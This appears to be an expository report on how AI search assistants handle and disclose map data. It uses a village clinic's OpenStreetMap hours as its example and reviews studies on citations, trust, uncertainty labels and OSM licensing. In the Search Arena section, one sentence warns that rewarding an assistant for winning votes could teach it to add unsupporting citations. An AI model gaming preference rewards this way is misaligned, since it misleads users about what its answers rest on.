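Here A is the agreement between the original retrieved text and the results of the new searches, and B is the agreement between the model's original and new statements from memory. If memory has the higher trust score, BRIDGE relies on it when the score is above 0.5 and otherwise declines to answer. If retrieved text has the higher score, BRIDGE uses it when the score is at least 1.1, declines to answer when the score is below 0.5, and searches again when the score is in between. After three unsuccessful rounds, it declines to answer.

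On the team's own multiple-choice test, BRIDGE reached 77.9% accuracy with GPT-3.5-turbo and 85.5% with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. The best competing method reached 66.4% with each model. The decision rules mattered most when neither source was right. GPT-3.5-turbo correctly declined to answer 50.8% of those questions with the rules, but only 7.9% when given the same texts and scores without the rules.

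These models had no training data from after February 2023. The researchers created the false texts by swapping one name or fact for another, but real conflicts are more complicated. The model probably learned nothing useful about a village clinic in training, so the choice is mostly between relying on the records and abstaining.

Copied map data can also inflate the trust score. In the clinic example, r = 0.9 and B = 0.5. If the new searches mostly disagree with the first record and A is 0.4, the score for retrieved text is 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.5) = 0.81, and BRIDGE searches again. If the searches instead find three travel sites that copied the first record, A might rise to 0.8 and the score to 1.17, enough for BRIDGE to answer with the old closing time. The system should therefore remove copies before it measures agreement.

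## Telling users what an answer rests on

Once a system has settled on a closing time, it has to decide what else to tell the patient. It can name whoever supplied the data (attribution). It can describe how the data reached the answer, including who entered it, when, and which copies it passed through (provenance). It can also indicate how far the patient should rely on the answer (stated uncertainty). For the clinic, these might be:

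| | What the user learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Who supplied the data | OpenStreetMap |
| Provenance | How it reached the answer | A mapper entered the hours four years ago, and the assistant read them from a copy made in March |
| Stated uncertainty | How far to rely on it | The hours may well have changed since then |

The credit "Source: OpenStreetMap" identifies the database but not who entered the data or when. A clinic's opening hours get the same credit whether a nurse there entered them last week or a visitor guessed them ten years ago. The credit also doesn't show whether AI generated the data. HeiGIT's *Transparency and trust in collaborative mapping* warns that people may add AI-generated data to OpenStreetMap without declaring it. Some datasets keep more detailed records of where their data came from, such as Overture's files linking its buildings to the sources'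 own records, but users see these details only if the assistant passes them on.

Data can lose its attribution when it changes hands. Kazazi (2026), in *Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2026-03-09*, records a French mapper's complaint to the OpenStreetMap Foundation, the non-profit that supports OpenStreetMap (OSM). Dopper, a water-bottle company, had apparently added more than 130,000 drinking-water taps to Google Maps, where the entries linked to its website. The mapper couldn't prove that all the taps came from OSM, but every one they checked had exactly the same coordinates on both maps, even where the tap no longer existed. A hiker who looked at both maps could have taken the match as independent confirmation that there was water ahead.

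### The argument that disclosure is enough

No system can be right about every clinic, and users differ in how much error they can tolerate. Perhaps it is enough to disclose the sources and leave the judgement to the user. This argument assumes that users see the disclosure, understand it and act on it, and some users drop out at each step. Suppose 60% of patients notice a date beside the closing time, half of those realise that four years is a long time for opening hours, and a third of those phone the clinic. Only 10% of patients then make the call. (The figures are invented.)

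Some evidence supports disclosure. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of RAG answers, one objectively better than the other, and asked which was more trustworthy. People chose the better answer significantly more often when they also got an explanation of its sources, its factual support or its coverage of the subject. Clear wording, practical advice and prior knowledge also influenced their choices. Outside an experiment, however, users usually get only one answer and have no worse one to compare it with.

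### How often people check

Pew Research Center (2025) analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google search page had an AI summary, participants clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

Questions and long searches produce summaries more often than short searches do, so comparing 8% with 15% does not isolate the effect of summaries. Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* (2025). Pew also repeated the searches in April to find out which ones produced summaries, so some users may have seen a different summary or none. But even if half of the visits counted as having a summary had none, the rate of clicks on the summaries'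 sources would only double to 2%.

People checked citations more often in an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. The 303 participants asked a chatbot their own questions and received answers with zero, one or five citations. They checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. The study counted this as checking even if they only moved the mouse over a citation to reveal its web address.

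Low rates of checking matter most in sparse regions. If 20 people a year ask an assistant about a village clinic and 1% of them follow the link to the source, someone checks it about once every five years. For a city clinic with 2,000 such questions a year, someone checks about every two and a half weeks.

Following the link may not reveal the error either, since the clinic's OSM entry also gives six o'clock. The patient would have to check the entry's history, phone the clinic or go there to find a reason to doubt that time.

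### How citations affect trust

Most users who don't open a citation still see it, and it affects how much they trust the answer. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control and vaccines, and rated how much they trusted it. Links raised their trust and their willingness to share the answer, and broken or made-up links had the same effect as valid ones.

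Links raised trust significantly for only three of the nine topics. Neither vaccines nor healthcare was among them, so the effect might be small for a question about a clinic. Links also led participants to click more and spend longer on the results, which is a benefit if the links are good.

Some participants in the chatbot experiment received citations picked at random from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues found that answers with these irrelevant citations still earned more trust than answers with none, though less than answers with relevant ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one. Participants who checked a random citation gave an average rating of 7.55 out of 10, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Sceptical people may be more likely to check, but the result suggests that checking keeps irrelevant citations from raising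 trust among the few who do it.

In this experiment, the chatbot wrote each answer first, and software then searched Google for pages that matched it. Even when a citation added this way is relevant and supports the answer, it is not the source of the answer.

### Votes in Search Arena

The largest set of data on users' preferences comes from Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*. On a public website, people typed in a question, received answers from two anonymous AI search systems and voted for the better one. Between March and May 2025, the researchers collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which in simplified form is

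ln[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = strength of A − strength of B + β × (difference in a feature)

The feature might be the normalised number of citations. A positive β means that answers with more of the feature tended to win.

| Feature of the answer | β |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 |
| Citations that are irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 |
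| Technical sites, such as Stack Overflow | 0.07 |
| Community platforms, such as Substack | 0.06 |
| Social media | 0.06 |
| Wikipedia | −0.07 |

Supporting and irrelevant citations had almost the same association with winning. An answer that led an otherwise equal answer by one unit in supporting citations had a 57.2% chance of winning, compared with 56.7% for the same lead in irrelevant citations. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

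These results are correlations, because the researchers didn't add or remove citations to see whether votes changed. Longer answers tend to have more citations of every kind, so length may explain part of the association. The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from about 800 conversations, for which a language model judged whether each cited page supported the claim. The votes are also partly a matter of taste. When three experts judged 100 of the pairs, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

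Users may have disliked Wikipedia for reasons other than inaccuracy. Miroyan and colleagues looked at losing answers that cited it and suggest that its articles are often too broad for the question, or not recent enough for a question about current events. Users may likewise have preferred community platforms for their practical advice rather than their accuracy. A local forum may be the better source for a clinic's closing time, but these votes don't establish that.

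The researchers suggest training models on the data to predict human preferences. A developer who rewarded an assistant for winning such votes could teach it to add citations whether or not they support the answer.

### How people read uncertainty

If citations raise trust too easily, showing uncertainty might lower it. Li and Aral tested this by colouring parts of the answer green where the AI was confident and orange where it was not. Trust fell whether they used orange alone or both colours, and it fell further with orange alone. They conclude that revealing an AI's confidence lowers trust whether that confidence is high or low. But they did not test green alone, so the orange passages could explain both results.

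Lower trust can also be the right response. Such a warning is meant to help people tell true statements from false ones, but the experiment didn't measure whether participants got better at this. However, participants who saw the colours clicked less and spent less time on the results, so the warning didn't prompt them to investigate.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on labels in social media, reviews earlier research on news sites that told readers in detail how they used AI and who supervised it. These accounts led readers to check sources more, but they lowered trust and subscriptions even though readers preferred the detail. The review also finds that labels that only disclosed AI origin did little to change whether people intended to engage with a post. Labels that warned of possible harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. By analogy, "these hours may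 be out of date" would probably change more decisions than "volunteers wrote this".

People misread uncertainty on maps too. The US National Hurricane Center draws a widening cone around a storm's forecast path, and the storm's centre stays inside the cone about two thirds of the time. Many people think the cone widens because the storm will grow, or that places just outside it are safe. If an assistant shaded thinly mapped districts grey, users might similarly think that hardly anyone lives there.

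An AI's explanation of its own answer is a poor substitute for the evidence. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents: the full source text, selected passages, and explanations by a language model. The explanations made checking quick, but they led people to trust the AI too much and miss more of its errors. A map assistant should probably show the relevant field and its date rather than the model's explanation of why the record is reliable.

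### What the OpenStreetMap licence requires

OpenStreetMap's data is licensed under the Open Database License (ODbL), which allows any use, including commercial use, but requires anyone who uses the data publicly to credit the source. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *OpenStreetMap Attribution Guideline* (2021) calls for a credit that is visible without a click, appears near the result or in another customary place, and gives people a way to learn about the licence. The foundation presents the guideline as a safe harbour, meaning it believes that following it will satisfy the licence, but the licence takes precedence.

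For AI, the guidance depends on how a developer uses the data:

| Use | Guidance |
|---|---|
| A training dataset with a substantial extract from OSM | Make it available under the ODbL if it is in public use |
| A model trained on that dataset | Credit OSM in the documentation |
| The model's predictions | No duty, unless they recreate a substantial part of OSM |
| A service that looks up places or addresses in OSM | Credit OSM in the service and in any app that includes it |
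| A language model's answer from retrieved OSM records | No specific rule |

When the foundation wrote the part on machine learning, it was thinking of a model that learns to find buildings in aerial images. An assistant that looks up a clinic is closer to a geocoder, a program that turns a place name or address into coordinates, or the reverse. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Geocoding* (2017) requires the app to credit OSM but lets people store individual results without attaching the credit to each one. A separate exemption for collections of results covers only names, addresses and coordinates, so an assistant that stored thousands of opening hours could not rely on it.

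Some of the licence's duties do not apply to very small extracts. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Substantial* (2014) defines these as one-time extractions of fewer than 100 features or of an area with up to 1,000 inhabitants. Someone who copies the data for a single village may therefore not have to credit OSM, even though users most need to know the source for places that small. An assistant that answers questions all day could hardly claim this exemption, because the foundation counts repeated small extractions as one large one.

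None of these rules requires a date, a measure of completeness or a warning. An app can comply by putting one line in the corner of a map, without telling the patient that the hours are four years old. The licence isn't at fault, because its purpose is to credit contributors and keep the data open.

### One answer in three versions

Suppose a patient in a village asks at five o'clock whether the clinic is still open. The assistant has found a single OSM record and no official source. (The clinic and the telephone number are invented.) It could answer in any of these ways:

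| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Bare | St Anne's Clinic is open until six o'clock. |
| With a citation | St Anne's Clinic is open until six o'clock. Source: OpenStreetMap. |
| With date, coverage and a way to check | OpenStreetMap lists St Anne's Clinic as open until six o'clock, but nobody has edited the entry for four years. Few people map this district, so the map may be missing other clinics. Phone 555 0142 before you set out. |

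The bare answer sounds certain, as search-based answers tend to, but the earlier estimate for a four-year-old entry gives only about a 40% chance that six o'clock is still right. The citation doesn't change that chance, though it may well make the patient trust the answer more.

In the longest version, the date gives the patient a reason to doubt the hours, and the sentence on coverage applies only to clinics that the map may lack. The wording "Nobody has edited the entry" is deliberate, because the edit history supports it, whereas "last checked four years ago" would claim that somebody had checked the hours then. The phone number comes from the same record and may also be out of date, but a patient who calls will notice if the line is dead, whereas they can't tell from the entry that a closing time is wrong.

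The answer leaves out the 40% because that figure depends on an assumed rate of change. If researchers measured how often clinics in such districts change their hours, the assistant could reasonably give a figure. If the assistant also had the ministry's newer record, it should lead with five o'clock and mention that OSM lists six, since the patient's decision depends on the difference.

### The costs of a fuller answer

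The longest version has 39 words, and the bare one has eight. Even the longest is short for AI search, where the typical summary in Pew Research Center's study had 67 words. Length is a bigger problem when an assistant speaks its answers aloud or lists ten clinics with a warning for each. It could instead give one warning for the whole list and details for the clinic the user chooses.

Warnings lose their effect if users see them all the time. In the earlier model of how errors persist, the listed hours were wrong 5% of the time for a city clinic and 83% for a village one. An assistant that warned about both would raise a false alarm 19 times out of 20 in the city, and users might learn to skip the warning before they needed it in a village. It makes more sense to warn only when an error is fairly likely and would change what the user does. Someone choosing between two nearby cafés may not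 need a warning.

Warnings may do the most harm in places with little data. If most answers about villages carry a warning and most answers about cities don't, users may come to distrust the village clinics as well as the data about them. A patient might travel to a hospital in the district capital because its entry looks more reliable, even though the village clinic is open and could have treated them. If fewer people visited the clinic, there would also be fewer who could correct the map.

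The assistant should warn the user specifically about the clinic's closing time. A general warning such as "Data in this area may be unreliable" would also cast doubt on the clinic's location. General warnings can also mislead the model that writes the answer, as one did in Hanoi. The assistant should date official records as well as volunteered ones. If it gives the age of OSM's entry but not the ministry's, the user may assume that the official hours are current when nobody has confirmed them for six years.

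These drawbacks are a reason to test the wording on real decisions. A useful test would give people answers about clinics whose opening hours researchers had checked, then count wasted journeys and needless detours. Researchers can't tell a good warning from a bad one by asking people how much they trust an answer, because an answer that deserves little trust should get a low rating.

### Sending corrections back

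A patient who finds a clinic locked at five when OpenStreetMap lists it as open has better evidence than the map, and an assistant that names its source can help the patient report the error. The OpenStreetMap Foundation requires credit partly because people who learn where a map comes from may start to contribute. A link to the clinic's entry would be more useful for this than a link to OpenStreetMap's home page. The assistant could also ask what the patient saw and offer to send a note to mappers.

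Even a low rate of reporting would help in a village like the one in the earlier model, where an error would otherwise last 25 years on average. If 20 people a year ask an assistant about the clinic and 5% of them report what they found, there will be about one report a year. These rates are guesses, and somebody still has to act on the report. A rival business could send false reports, so a mapper should check reports where possible, and the assistant shouldn't treat several from one person as independent.

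According to the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence and Legal FAQ*, contributors may add what they have observed themselves but may not copy from Google's services. An assistant that corrected a closing time in OSM using Google Maps would break this rule. It could copy the time from the ministry's register only if the register's licence was compatible or the ministry agreed.

Software can still suggest where mappers should look. In March 2026 the foundation's licensing group considered a map that uses the number of Strava users walking or running along a footpath to estimate whether it is open to the public. Kazazi records that the group thought such estimates could be useful to mappers, provided they checked each path on the ground or in images before editing OSM. An assistant could similarly flag clinics for mappers to check when users' reports conflict with the map.

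A company may prefer to correct only its own copy. The OpenStreetMap Foundation would rather companies add their improvements to OSM itself but doesn't require it. If a company uses its corrected copy publicly, however, it must make that database available under the ODbL, or provide it on request to people who receive maps or other finished works made from it. For a closing time, sending the correction to OSM is simpler, and the correction also reaches users of other assistants once those assistants update their copies.
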